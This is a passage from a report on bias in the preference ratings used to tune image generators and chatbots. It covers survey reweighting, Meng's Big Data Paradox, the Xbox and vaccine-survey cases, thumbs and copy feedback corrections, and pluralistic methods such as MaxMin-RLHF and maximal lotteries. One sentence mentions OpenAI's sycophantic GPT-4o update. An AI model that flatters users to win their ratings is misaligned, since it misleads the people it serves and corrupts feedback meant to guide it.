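| Guo and colleagues (Stable Diffusion 3.5) | Reward | Generator and training method | App users' or an automatic test's |

*BA-DPO* (2026) attached names associated with different genders and races to a model's answers, then simulated 60 raters with known biases for or against those names. The starting model used each group of names equally often, so any imbalance after tuning must have come from the preference data. Because the raters were simulated, the study can show how a bias passes into a model, but not whether real volunteers have that bias.

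Researchers seldom do this with real people because, according to the same paper, few public datasets identify which rater made each choice. Without that information, a researcher can't split the ratings by group and train a model on each part. One dataset that does identify raters, MultiPref, has about 31,000 judgements by 227 annotators after ties are removed.

No published experiment seems to have tuned the same generator on volunteers' choices and on those of a recruited sample. Such an experiment should use several values of β for each group. If the two tuned generators favoured different styles at every β, the difference would come from the raters. If lowering β reduced variety at the same rate in both, the loss would come from optimisation.

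## Whether reweighting can correct the sample

A developer who has a lopsided set of ratings can try to correct it by giving some ratings more weight than others. Pollsters have long done this when too many people of one kind answer a survey. It sometimes works very well, but it can also leave most of the error in place, and the developer cannot tell from the ratings alone when that has happened.

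### Weights for groups and for people

Post-stratification means estimating each group's preference separately and then averaging the groups by their true shares of the population:

estimate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × share of its raters who prefer A)

Post-stratification weights each group's ratings by that group's share of the population. Suppose 10% of the public are enthusiasts, and 80% of enthusiasts prefer a glossy picture style to a plain one, compared with 40% of everybody else. Support among the public is then 44% (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40). If 8,000 of the 10,000 people who rate pictures are enthusiasts, the raw ratings put support at 72%. Weighting the enthusiasts' 80% by one tenth and the others' 40% by nine tenths recovers the 44%. HUMAINE's census adjustment used the same principle.

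Propensity weighting starts from the individual rating and gives it the weight

weight = 1 / estimated chance that this person would rate

In the example, 8% of enthusiasts rated, so each of their ratings counts 12.5 times. Only 0.22% of the others rated, so each of their ratings counts 450 times. The weighted figure is again 44%, because the two methods are arithmetically equivalent for groups this simple. Propensity weighting is more flexible, since a statistical model can estimate each user's chance of rating from many traits, such as age and hours of use. But Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, warns that a slightly wrong estimate of a tiny chance can produce an enormous weight that dominates the result.

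A developer can use the weights in training by multiplying the penalty for each comparison, −log σ(r_w − r_l), by the weight of the person who made the comparison. In the example, this changes the glossy style's lead in the Bradley–Terry score from 0.94 to −0.24, so the tuned generator would favour the plain style. Strong tuning would still reduce variety, as it would with a perfect sample.

### Raters and non-raters in the same group

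The calculation works only if, within each group, the people who rate resemble those who don't. Suppose the public's tastes stay the same, but 60% of the non-enthusiasts who rate prefer the glossy style, instead of 40%. The raw figure is now 76%. Weighting lowers it to 62%, so the developer still concludes that most people prefer the glossy style, when most prefer the plain one.

Here 1,200 of the 360,000 non-enthusiasts who prefer the glossy style gave a rating, compared with 800 of the 540,000 who prefer the plain one, so those who prefer the glossy style were 2.25 times as likely to rate. The ratings are therefore missing not at random, even among people who look the same to the developer. The 10,000 ratings would be identical if 60% of all non-enthusiasts preferred the glossy style instead of 40%, so no analysis of the ratings alone can distinguish the two cases.

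Dividing raters into smaller groups sometimes solves the problem. If the extra fans of glossy pictures rated more often because they were young, and young people like glossy pictures, the developer could split the non-enthusiasts by age. That wouldn't help if these fans rated more often because they enjoyed looking at glossy pictures.

Reweighting also requires raters from every group, because a group with no raters has no ratings to weight. Suppose 30% of the public never opens the app, and weighting correctly puts support for the glossy style at 50% among the other 70%. Support among the whole public could then be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A developer can narrow that range by assuming that non-users resemble light users, but the ratings provide no evidence for this.

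### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, since a few heavily weighted people can move it a long way. The effective sample size describes this cost:

effective sample size = number of ratings / (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, or their standard deviation divided by their mean. In the example, a non-enthusiast's rating weighs 36 times as much as an enthusiast's, CV² is about 3.06, and the 10,000 ratings have an effective sample size of about 2,460. (The same formula gives the effective number of raters, used earlier for datasets that a few people dominate.) The margin of error roughly doubles, from one percentage point to two, but this increase is small compared with the 28-point error that reweighting removes.

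However, this formula measures only random error. When the non-enthusiasts who gave ratings were not typical of non-enthusiasts, the weighted estimate was 62%, give or take two points, but the true figure was 44%. A random sample of about eight people would typically be as accurate.

### How a tiny correlation spoils a huge sample

Meng worked out exactly how much damage self-selection does. For the plain average of any set of responses,

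error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responds, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when people divide evenly between two options. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between responding and holding the opinion. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any sample as long as people report their opinions truthfully.

Suppose 1% of a population responds, opinion divides evenly, and ρ is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The typical error of a random sample of n people is σ/√n, and setting the two equal gives

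n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) ≈ 400

Suppose ten million people in a population of a billion each gave one rating, and the correlation between preferring A and leaving a rating were 0.005. Their ratings would be worth about 400 random ones. A correlation this small arises when 1.05% of the people who prefer A leave a rating and 0.95% of those who prefer B do.

A larger dataset can make a developer more confident in a biased estimate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. The usual margin of error for ten million responses is about 0.03 points, so a developer who relied on it would be very confident in a figure that is wrong by 2.5 points.

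In this framework, weighting can bring the correlation closer to zero, but it also increases the middle term to √((1 − f + CV²)/f). With the weights in the glossy example, that term doubles, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than half.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample itself, because everyone in it responded. Meng could estimate it for the 2016 US presidential election because the vote count later showed how many people supported Donald Trump. Across all voters, the correlation between answering one large election survey and supporting Trump was about −0.005. By a rough estimate, the final weeks' polls together reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, and with that correlation they too were about as accurate as 400 random responses. Preferences about pictures or chatbot answers have no equivalent of a vote count to check the sample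 against.

### Gamers who predicted an election

The best-known success of reweighting is in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015), which used an opt-in poll of about 346,000 people on the Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. Before reweighting, the answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

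Before participants answered their first poll, Wang and colleagues asked for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and vote in the previous presidential election. The possible combinations of answers defined 176,256 groups, about one for every two participants. These groups were too small for plain averages to be useful, and some were empty, so the researchers fitted a regression that estimates each group's preference partly from similar groups. They then weighted these estimates by each group's share of voters in the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, their estimate of support for Barack Obama was 0.6 points from the result.

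One close national figure could be luck, since Obama won 52% of the two-party vote and a guess of 50% would have missed by only two points. The estimates for parts of the electorate are more convincing. Among broad groups such as women or college graduates, the median difference between the estimates and the 2012 exit poll was 1.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who can't have been common among Xbox users, the estimate was 49.5% and the exit poll figure was 48.5%.

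The adjustment probably worked largely because the survey asked about politics. Once a statistician knows someone's party and last vote, knowing that they own a games console may add little to a prediction of their next vote. Age and sex would have been much weaker substitutes. Using the same Xbox panel, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party and found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in whether Democrats or Republicans were responding, and that few people changed their minds. With an adjustment for age and sex alone, this could have looked like a swing in opinion.

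### Surveys that misjudged vaccination

In 2021, two very large American surveys greatly overestimated how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared them and a much smaller poll with official counts. The table shows the errors that remained after weighting.

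| Survey | Responses per round | Main weighting traits | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 | Age, sex, state, education, race | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party in some rounds | 4 points |

The Facebook survey did not weight for education. People without a four-year degree were less likely to have had a vaccine, and even after weighting, their share of the sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low. In April, the survey's quarter of a million weekly responses gave an estimate of vaccine uptake no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

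The lack of weighting for education and race can't be the whole explanation, because Household Pulse weighted for both and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and rural residence contributed to the error. Neither survey recorded party, and the law bars census agencies from asking about it. Among white women in their forties with a high school education, for example, those who answered an emailed government survey may well have been more willing to accept a vaccine than those who ignored it.

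Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Bradley and colleagues took one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll and weighted it only by age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The poll's overestimate was 2 points, while Facebook's at the time was 11. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gives a tablet and internet access to people who have none. Only 21 participants in that round came from this offline group, yet leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point. A smaller sample did not guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

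### Comparisons may survive better than levels

A biased sample can still be useful for measuring differences. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, examined the Facebook survey in the United States and India. In India, its 25,000 weekly responses were about as informative as two random ones for estimating how many people had received a vaccine, but as informative as about 1,900 for estimating the change from one week to the next. In the United States, the figures were 15 and about 10,000. The survey also estimated the gap between men and women much more accurately than the overall level, because subtracting one biased figure from another removes the error they share.

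However, the remaining error can accumulate. The American survey typically overstated the weekly increase by 0.7 points, which is small for one week but adds up to about ten points over the 14 weeks studied. Bradley and colleagues likewise found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

For generative models, this suggests that volunteers' ratings may be more reliable for judging whether version 2 beats version 1 than for estimating how many people are happy with either. But this holds only if the volunteers' bias is about the same for both versions. When OpenAI compared its sycophantic GPT-4o update with the older model, users who liked flattery had a reason to favour the update, so subtracting one model's score from the other's would not have removed their influence.

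### Correcting sparse thumbs

Unlike these surveys, most research on correcting AI feedback adjusts for which answers attract a reaction, not for the traits of the people who react.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, a May 2026 paper from the technology company Cisco, tests whether the share of good answers can be recovered from clicks when dissatisfied users click more often. It uses UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The paper counts a score of 7 or more as good and takes the resulting share, 62.5%, as the truth. It then hides the scores and simulates thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones within each topic.

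| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the thumbs | 26.2% | 36 points |
| Propensity weighting by topic | 37.9% | 25 points |
| Bayesian model with vague assumptions about clicking | 30.0% | 32 points |
| Same model, given typical click rates | 54.8% | 8 points |

Weighting by topic helped only a little because it corrects for differences in click rates between topics, and most of the bias arose within topics. More elaborate models fail because the developer has only two counts from which to estimate three unknowns: the share of good answers and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 1,000 answers on one topic receive 50 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs. Those counts could arise if 500 answers were good and 10% of all users clicked, or if 833 were good and 6% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones clicked.

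The researchers built into the successful model the extra information that around 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to, with a generous allowance for error in both figures. Its 95% range was still wide, from 38% to 72%, but it contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with fresh simulated clicks. The model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points as the researchers varied the strength of the bias.

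These assumptions suited the simulation well. The simulated click rates for satisfied users ran from 2% to 12%, so their average was exactly 7%. When the researchers removed the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the plain average was off by 2.5 points and the informed model by 12.5, because it was correcting a bias that no longer existed. A real product could break the assumptions more severely if, like Meta's Love button, it gave dissatisfied users nothing to press.

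The researchers suggest that a developer can estimate suitable click rates from the thumbs on a product's dashboard. But the dashboard shows thumbs as a share of all answers, not the click rate among satisfied users, so the developer must still guess how many users are satisfied. The developer could check the estimate directly with a small set of answers whose quality is known.

### Learning from copies

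Many users who never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down still copy or share answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on such behaviour with a method named ImplicitRM. They assume that the chance of a copy, like that of a Love reaction, is the chance that the user likes the answer times the chance that the user would act on an answer they liked. ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate liking and another to estimate acting. For each uncopied answer, it calculates how likely it is that the user liked it but didn't act, disliked it but would have copied a good answer, or neither liked it nor was inclined to act. Both models are then trained on those probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

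The researchers tested this on three public datasets in which people or an AI model had scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness or safety. They turned the scores into likes and dislikes, simulated which liked answers users would copy, and did not change the test labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

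| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Basic propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other existing methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM beats the simplest method by a large margin but the best alternative by only 0.03 to 0.05. On HelpSteer, basic propensity weighting did worse than no correction. This weighting accounts for some answers being copied more often than others, but it still treats uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM helps more when users copy fewer of the answers they like. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when users copied a tenth of those answers and 0.10 when they copied nine tenths.

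The better reward model also produced a safer chatbot. After training with it, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 scored 0.88 on the safety test WildGuardMix, compared with 0.77 after training with the simplest reward model and 0.84 with the best alternative. Another language model graded the test.

As with thumbs, the rate of copying doesn't determine how many answers users like. If users copy 10% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 20% and copy half of those, or like half and copy 20% of those. The researchers' proof that their training target is unbiased assumes that the method has already estimated these probabilities correctly. They also assume that a copy always means approval, so someone who copies a faulty answer to complain about it would count as a satisfied user.

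### Weighting votes towards a target

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) uses a small, trusted set of preferences to determine how much each real vote from Arena should count. The research team includes Arena's chief executive.

The method doesn't require anyone to specify which voters are unusual or why. Every vote starts with the same weight. The method trains a reward model on the votes, then calculates how giving each vote slightly more weight would have changed the model's error on the trusted set. It raises the weight of votes that would have reduced the error, lowers the weight of the others, and trains the model again.

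In one test, the researchers used 155,577 Arena votes and a trusted set of 6,796 preferences about mathematics, science and programming, where either qualified people had labelled the preferences or a program had checked the answers. They measured the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) on another 6,796 examples not used to set the weights. Lower is better, and guessing by coin flip scores 0.693. Ordinary training on the Arena votes scored 0.663, and the learned weights reduced this to 0.557. That is roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the preferred answer from 52% to 57% on every example. Unlike in the tests on thumbs and copies, both the votes and the labels used to judge the result were real.

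In tests on a smaller set of Arena votes, Driss and colleagues found that holding back 250 trusted examples to set the weights and training on the rest worked better than adding them all to the training data, as a developer with 6,796 such examples could do. This held at each of the four budgets they tried. In another experiment they mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs, and the weighting repaired nearly all the damage.

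The target was expert judgement, so none of this makes Arena's voters more representative of the general public. Weights that favour science experts may reduce the influence of sincere votes by people with other tastes. But if the trusted set came from a random sample of the public, the same method would push the reward model towards the public's preferences, even though Arena doesn't know who its voters are. No published test seems to have done this. The correction would also be limited, because the weights can't be negative and a preference that hardly any voter expressed would remain scarce.

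### What most preference datasets lack

Reweighting by group requires a record of each rater's traits. Most public preference datasets lack one, and a developer can't add it afterwards. Such records can also be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' Indian data, 84% of the Facebook survey's respondents said they were men. Weighting should have reduced this to the population share of about 52%, but reduced it only to 66%. Facebook had calculated the weights from users' profiles, and in India people often share accounts or misstate their gender publicly. Raters on an anonymous picture app would have similar reasons to give careless answers.

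The most useful traits for reweighting are those closely related to the preference, as party and past vote were for the Xbox polls. For pictures, a developer could have every new rater judge the same ten pairs first, then group raters who gave similar answers. This might separate tastes far better than grouping by age or sex.

Weighting also requires knowing each group's share of the target population. A company usually knows these shares for its own users, because its logs include people who never rate. Companionship chats attract more hearts than spreadsheet questions, for example, and the company could correct for this without a survey. For the general public, a census provides shares by age, sex and education, but not by whether people enjoy generated pictures. The shares for the ten-pair groups would have to come from a separate survey.

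A developer needs a small random sample to find out whether the weighting worked. The developer could pick users at random, ask each to rate one answer, and remind those who don't reply. About 400 replies to the same question would give a margin of error of five percentage points, and about 1,100 would give three. The developer could also use these ratings to estimate the click rates, which can't be estimated from the thumbs alone, or as the trusted set for learned weights.

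Yang and colleagues used the small Axios-Ipsos poll to correct the American Facebook survey, which had underestimated reluctance to have a vaccine by about 13 percentage points. They used the poll to estimate how reluctance varied with vaccination, then combined this with the official vaccination count, which reduced the error to about one point. The comparison favors their method because they measured the error against estimates based on the same poll.

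People invited at random can still decline, so the resulting sample may not be random. A telephone survey in India that selected people at random got replies from 55% of them, a slightly higher rate than Axios-Ipsos had in the United States. After weighting, the Indian sample closely matched the census on age, sex, education and rural residence, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 points on average.

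## Keeping different tastes apart

Reweighting can at best recover the public's true average preference, and a model tuned to that average can still serve many people badly. Suppose 60% of the public loves vivid pictures, 40% loves muted ones, and both groups find a mild style acceptable. The table scores each style from 0 to 10.

| Style | Score from people who love vivid pictures (60%) | Score from people who love muted pictures (40%) | Average |
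|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Mild | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Muted | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The vivid style has the highest average, so a strongly tuned generator would produce it nearly every time, and four people in ten would keep getting pictures they dislike.

Pluralistic aggregation means combining preferences while keeping the disagreement between groups or people. A developer can score each group separately, hold a kind of vote, or fit the model to each user. Some developers follow one taste they have chosen instead of pooling many.

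Arena's votes suggest that users often have opposite tastes even when the average preference is mild. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, for a user with average tastes, an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical answer without one 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. Emoji also help an answer slightly on average, but 46% of users dislike them.

### How well an average predicts one person

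Goree, Khoo and Crandall, in *Correct for Whom?*, tested how well average scores predict individual choices. They used AADB, a collection of about 10,000 photographs that online workers had scored for aesthetic quality, and recruited 165 new people, mostly through university mailing lists. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs and chose the one they enjoyed more, or said that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found them too different to compare. The researchers predicted a choice when the gap between the two photographs' average AADB scores was above a threshold, and one of the other three answers when it was below. They set the threshold to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

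Even so, the average scores predicted only 42.7% of the answers, compared with about a third for random guessing among three outcomes. Accuracy ranged from 29% for one participant to 58% for another, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores represent some people's tastes much better than others'.

That range is weak evidence that the scores predict some people's choices worse than others', because each person's figure comes from only 80 pairs. If the scores predicted everyone's choices equally well, chance would still give a standard deviation of √(0.427 × 0.573 / 80), or 5.5 percentage points, and a range of roughly 28% to 57% across 165 people. The study is still good evidence that these averages predict individuals poorly. The wording had also changed, since the original workers rated a photograph's aesthetics and the new participants chose what they enjoyed.

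Newer reward models do somewhat better on newer pictures. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from about 200 people on 5,077 pictures made by the generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana, with about 15 ratings per picture. In 64% of pairs, HPSv3 picked the picture that a particular person had rated higher, compared with 60% for ImageReward and 51% for the LAION predictor. Part of the difficulty is that people often have no strong preference. The researchers' own model was right on 66% of all pairs, and on nearly 80% excluding pairs that a person had rated almost equally.

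### Separate scores for separate groups

The most direct remedy is to train a reward model for each group and tune a separate generator with each model. In the example, both groups would then get pictures they score at 10, if the developer knows which group each user belongs to.

If a single generator has to serve everyone, the developer can train it for whichever group is worst off. A method called MaxMin-RLHF does this by choosing the model π that maximises

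(lowest average reward among the groups) − β × (divergence of π from the original model)

Each group's average reward comes from its own reward model, and the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. With a small β, the generator in the example would produce the mild style, which gives the worse-off group 5.5. The vivid style gives the worse-off group 0, and producing vivid and muted pictures equally often would give both groups 5. Average satisfaction across the whole public falls only slightly, from 6 to 5.5.

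The loss can be much larger, because group size has no effect on the objective. If only 1% of people loved muted pictures, the vivid style would average 9.9, and the method would still choose the mild one. A few careless ratings in a very small group could therefore change the pictures everyone gets.

The groups' scores must also be comparable, but Bradley–Terry scores alone are not, because only the gaps between scores within each group matter. If the developer added ten points to every score from the people who love muted pictures, both groups would score the vivid style at 10, making it the best style for the worst-off group. Developers can set a common zero, such as the average output of the original model, but they must still assume that one point means as much to each group.

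Where a dataset doesn't record groups, MaxMin-RLHF can infer them from the ratings. It starts with a guess about which raters belong together, fits a reward model to each cluster, moves each rater to the cluster whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats the last two steps. This requires several ratings from each person, because one vote each can't distinguish fixed tastes from mild leanings. If 73% of votes go to A, it could be that 73% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that every rater picks A 73% of the time. If each person votes on two similar pairs, their two votes would always match in the first case but only 61% of the time in the second (0.73² + 0.27²).

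Grouping people by age, sex or education may not separate their tastes well. Goree and colleagues tested whether such traits predicted when a participant would disagree with the average scores, and none did significantly. Together with the features of the photographs, these traits explained only 2.3% of the variation. However, the participants came largely from one university's mailing lists, so some groups were probably small. In *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) did find education important, along with experience of photography and art. They also found more disagreement about artworks than about photographs. Experience may therefore be a better basis for groups than age or sex. This matters for volunteer ratings because enthusiasts differ from other people in their experience.

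### Choosing by lottery

Voting methods don't need a common scale, because they use only the share of people who prefer each option to each other option. The difficulty is that a majority's preferences can run in a circle. Suppose people compare three chatbots and

- 55% prefer A to B
- 60% prefer B to C
- 65% prefer C to A

Most people can prefer chatbot A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if every person has a consistent ranking. No chatbot is then the clear winner, since each one loses to another. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model orders the chatbots by their total wins across all comparisons. It can therefore put B and C tied for first and A last, even though most people prefer B to C and most prefer A to B.

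A maximal lottery instead gives each option a probability, chosen so that no rival wins more than half the time against the lottery as a whole. Khalaf and colleagues start from the margin between each pair,

Mᵢⱼ = (wins of i over j − wins of j over i) / comparisons between them

and choose the probabilities pᵢ that make the lowest value of Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ, over all rivals j, as high as possible. Here the margins around the circle are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the solution is to use A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against A, for example, this lottery wins 1/3 × 50% + 1/2 × 45% + 1/6 × 65%, which is exactly 50%. It also wins 50% against B and against C.

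Adding weaker copies of a chatbot doesn't change the other chatbots' probabilities, whereas duplicates can disturb a Bradley–Terry ranking. This stability would be useful on a leaderboard where companies enter many versions of the same model.

An ordinary maximal lottery does nothing for a minority when majority preferences don't form a circle. In the picture example, 60% of people prefer the vivid style to either alternative, so the lottery produces it every time. Khalaf and colleagues designed a robust lottery for this problem. It allows for groups' true shares to differ from their shares of the votes, and maximises the win rate under the least favourable shares. The parameter ρ sets how far the shares can differ. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary lottery, and at ρ = 1 any one group could be the entire population.

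In the picture example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery produces vivid pictures half the time and muted pictures the other half. Counting a tie as half a win, people who love muted pictures then get a 25% win rate against their favourite style, up from 0% under the ordinary lottery. The robust lottery never produces the mild style, though training for the worst-off group would choose it. The votes show that both groups rank the mild style second, but not that both find it acceptable.

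Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, cast between April and July 2025. They grouped the votes by the four most common prompt languages: English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly every time. As ρ increased, other models such as o3 and Llama 4 Maverick gained a share. On votes held back for testing, the win rate rose in the worst-served language groups and fell modestly in the best-served one. The researchers found the same pattern in HUMAINE's votes when they grouped its participants by ethnicity.

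The robust lottery was also more stable. On Arena, the ordinary lottery's win rate was about six percentage points higher on the votes used to choose it than on new votes. For the robust lottery at ρ = 1, the gap was about two points.

The language groups may disagree less sharply than the paper suggests. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two groups drawn at random had opposite preferences 42–47% of the time. But the most divisive pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had been compared only 5 times in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. The 23 models form 253 possible pairs, so some would show large disagreements by chance. The improvement on held-out votes is better evidence that the groups differ, but they might differ because some models write poor Polish, not because Polish speakers have different tastes.

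A lottery also doesn't match people with what they like. People would get muted pictures half the time whether they love or hate them. Doing better requires information about the person asking.

### Fitting a model to one person

Fradkin and colleagues estimated the value of such information on Arena. Their simulated system chooses among ten chatbots, and they compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. The samples of users and prompts differ slightly between rows.

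| Information about the request | When the system chooses | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | After seeing ten answers | 54% |
| Prompt and 40 past choices by the user | After seeing ten answers | 60% |
| Prompt and the user's exact tastes | After seeing ten answers | 65% |
| Prompt only | Before any answer exists | 50% |
| Prompt and 40 past choices by the user | Before any answer exists | 54% |
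| Prompt and the user's exact tastes | Before any answer exists | 56% |

Most of the benefit depends on generating ten answers and using only one, which is expensive. Having ten different chatbots matters less. When the system knew the user's exact tastes and chose among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, it still won 61% of the time.

A cheaper approach is to tell one chatbot what the user likes. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as a request for concise answers, and added them to the prompt. On 100 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro with these instructions beat its ordinary answers 68% of the time, while choosing among ten chatbots won 65% of the time. Links account for 42% of the improvement over a new answer generated without instructions. The estimate counts links in an answer's favor even if they don't work, and the win rate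 would be 61% if links had no value.

All these win rates are predictions, because nobody voted on the personalised answers. Arena's data seldom link one person's votes across days, so the researchers could not measure any individual's lasting tastes. They estimated how much tastes vary across all votes, then simulated users with tastes drawn from that spread. If some of the variation comes from people wanting different things on different days, the value of knowing a user is lower than predicted. A field experiment in which the same people returned for several weeks would show how much of the variation is lasting.

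Maerten and colleagues tested personalisation for pictures on real people. Their model predicts a person's rating from the picture, the prompt, the person's background and a set of numbers that represents individual taste. It learns those numbers directly for people in its training data. For a new person, it uses their ratings of 15 pictures to find the five existing raters with the most similar tastes, then blends those raters' numbers.

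The clearest test used pairs of pictures on which two people disagreed. A model that scores a picture the same way for everyone must be right about one person and wrong about the other, so it gets 50%. The personalised model got 61% for people in its training data and 55% for new people. The gain of 5 percentage points for new people is small, given that each has to rate 15 pictures.

The researchers then used the predictor to improve prompts for six of the people in its training data. A language model wrote 20 versions of a prompt, an image generator made a picture from each, and the predictor chose the version to build on in the next round. In a blind test with 7,650 comparisons, pictures made for the person judging them had an Elo rating of 1065. Pictures made for one of the other people got 1038, ordinary pictures 1016, and pictures optimised with HPSv3 959.

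By the Elo formula, people would choose the picture made for them over the ordinary one 57% of the time, and over one made for somebody else 54% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from qualities these people liked in common. The low result for HPSv3 fits the earlier evidence that strong optimisation for a pooled reward can make pictures worse.

Personalising a model from a few ratings can also make it less accurate for some people. Goree and colleagues took an older model that adjusts average scores to individual taste and fitted it to 20 pairs from each participant. Its average accuracy on the other 80 pairs hardly changed, but the standard deviation across participants doubled from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points. Chance can explain most of the original spread but not the larger one, so the adjustment must have improved accuracy for some people and reduced it for others.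 The researchers suggest that it fails when the 20 pairs don't resemble the pictures a person judges later, or when the features the model uses don't describe that person's taste.

Developers could learn from what people already do instead of asking them for ratings. Guo and colleagues used ImageGem's logs from Civitai to predict which of 53,590 customised models a user would try next. The best method's ten suggestions included the right model 18% of the time, compared with 8% for a simple method based on similar items. But people may try a model out of curiosity, so this measures behaviour more than liking.

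The same researchers also edited the models themselves. They represented each customised model as a list of numbers, found the direction that separates models resembling a user's pictures from the others, and moved a model in that direction. They showed the method working for three users, but two AI systems, rather than the users, judged the results.

Another shortcut is to train on simulated users. In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an image generator that takes a user's liked and disliked pictures as part of its input. Their main dataset has nearly a million pictures and about 50,000 simulated users, each a language model given a list of around 50 likes and dislikes. They also used real choices from Pick-a-Pic, but first removed pictures that conflicted with broadly shared preferences. This may have removed some careless clicks, but it would also have removed the unusual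 tastes for which personalisation is most useful.

### One deliberate taste

A developer who doubts that any combination of tastes will look good can train for a single taste. The argument for this is that pooling tastes can favour a compromise that nobody loves, like the mild style in the example. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste, did well at producing unconventional pictures on request.

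Krea, the company behind it, has since built an image generator from scratch. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that image generators have become so reliable that many have settled on a narrow default look, which makes them less useful for exploring ideas. They partly blame the common practice of filtering training pictures by aesthetic score. For example, a scoring model may reject a photograph for blur that the photographer intended.

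For the first stage of training, they removed duplicates, AI-generated pictures, and pictures that language models couldn't describe properly. At higher resolutions they used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, never to show the model more of the highest-scoring ones. In the next stage they chose sources with good coverage of particular styles, grouped similar pictures, and sampled from the groups to keep rare subjects in the data. They also searched their captions for about five million Wikipedia subjects and gave priority to pictures of the rare subjects.

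Personal judgement enters most directly at the third stage, where Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Krea 2 on a small collection chosen by hand. They found that above a certain size, the collection's quality mattered far more than its scale. They then applied preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. They report that Krea 2 is among the top ten models on Artificial Analysis's image generation leaderboard.

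One objection to relying on a few curators is that they are an even smaller unrepresentative group than the app users they replace. Thousands of app users at least disagree with one another, while a few curators might have the same training and profession and live in the same city. The curators' idea of quality also determines which pictures count as good examples, just as the photographers' votes did for the LAION predictor.

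The objection is weaker if users can choose between models with different characters. People who dislike Krea's look could use another model, and the market would offer separate models for separate groups without anyone having to classify the users. But a company needs enough customers to pay for a model, so there might be no model for people with rare tastes. Fradkin and colleagues similarly warn that if most people stay with one chatbot provider, the industry may concentrate on the model that is best on average and neglect less common tastes.

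Krea 2 also lets users depart from its curators' default by supplying reference pictures, setting how strongly each one affects the style, and mixing several. The broad first stage matters here because a generator can't easily follow a reference to a style that was rare in its training data.

### People who left no ratings

Suppose a third group would love hand-drawn pictures but has never opened the app. Training for the worst-off group protects only the groups in the data, so it would still produce the mild style, even if the third group would score that style at 1 and be the worst off. Clustering the raters wouldn't reveal this group either.

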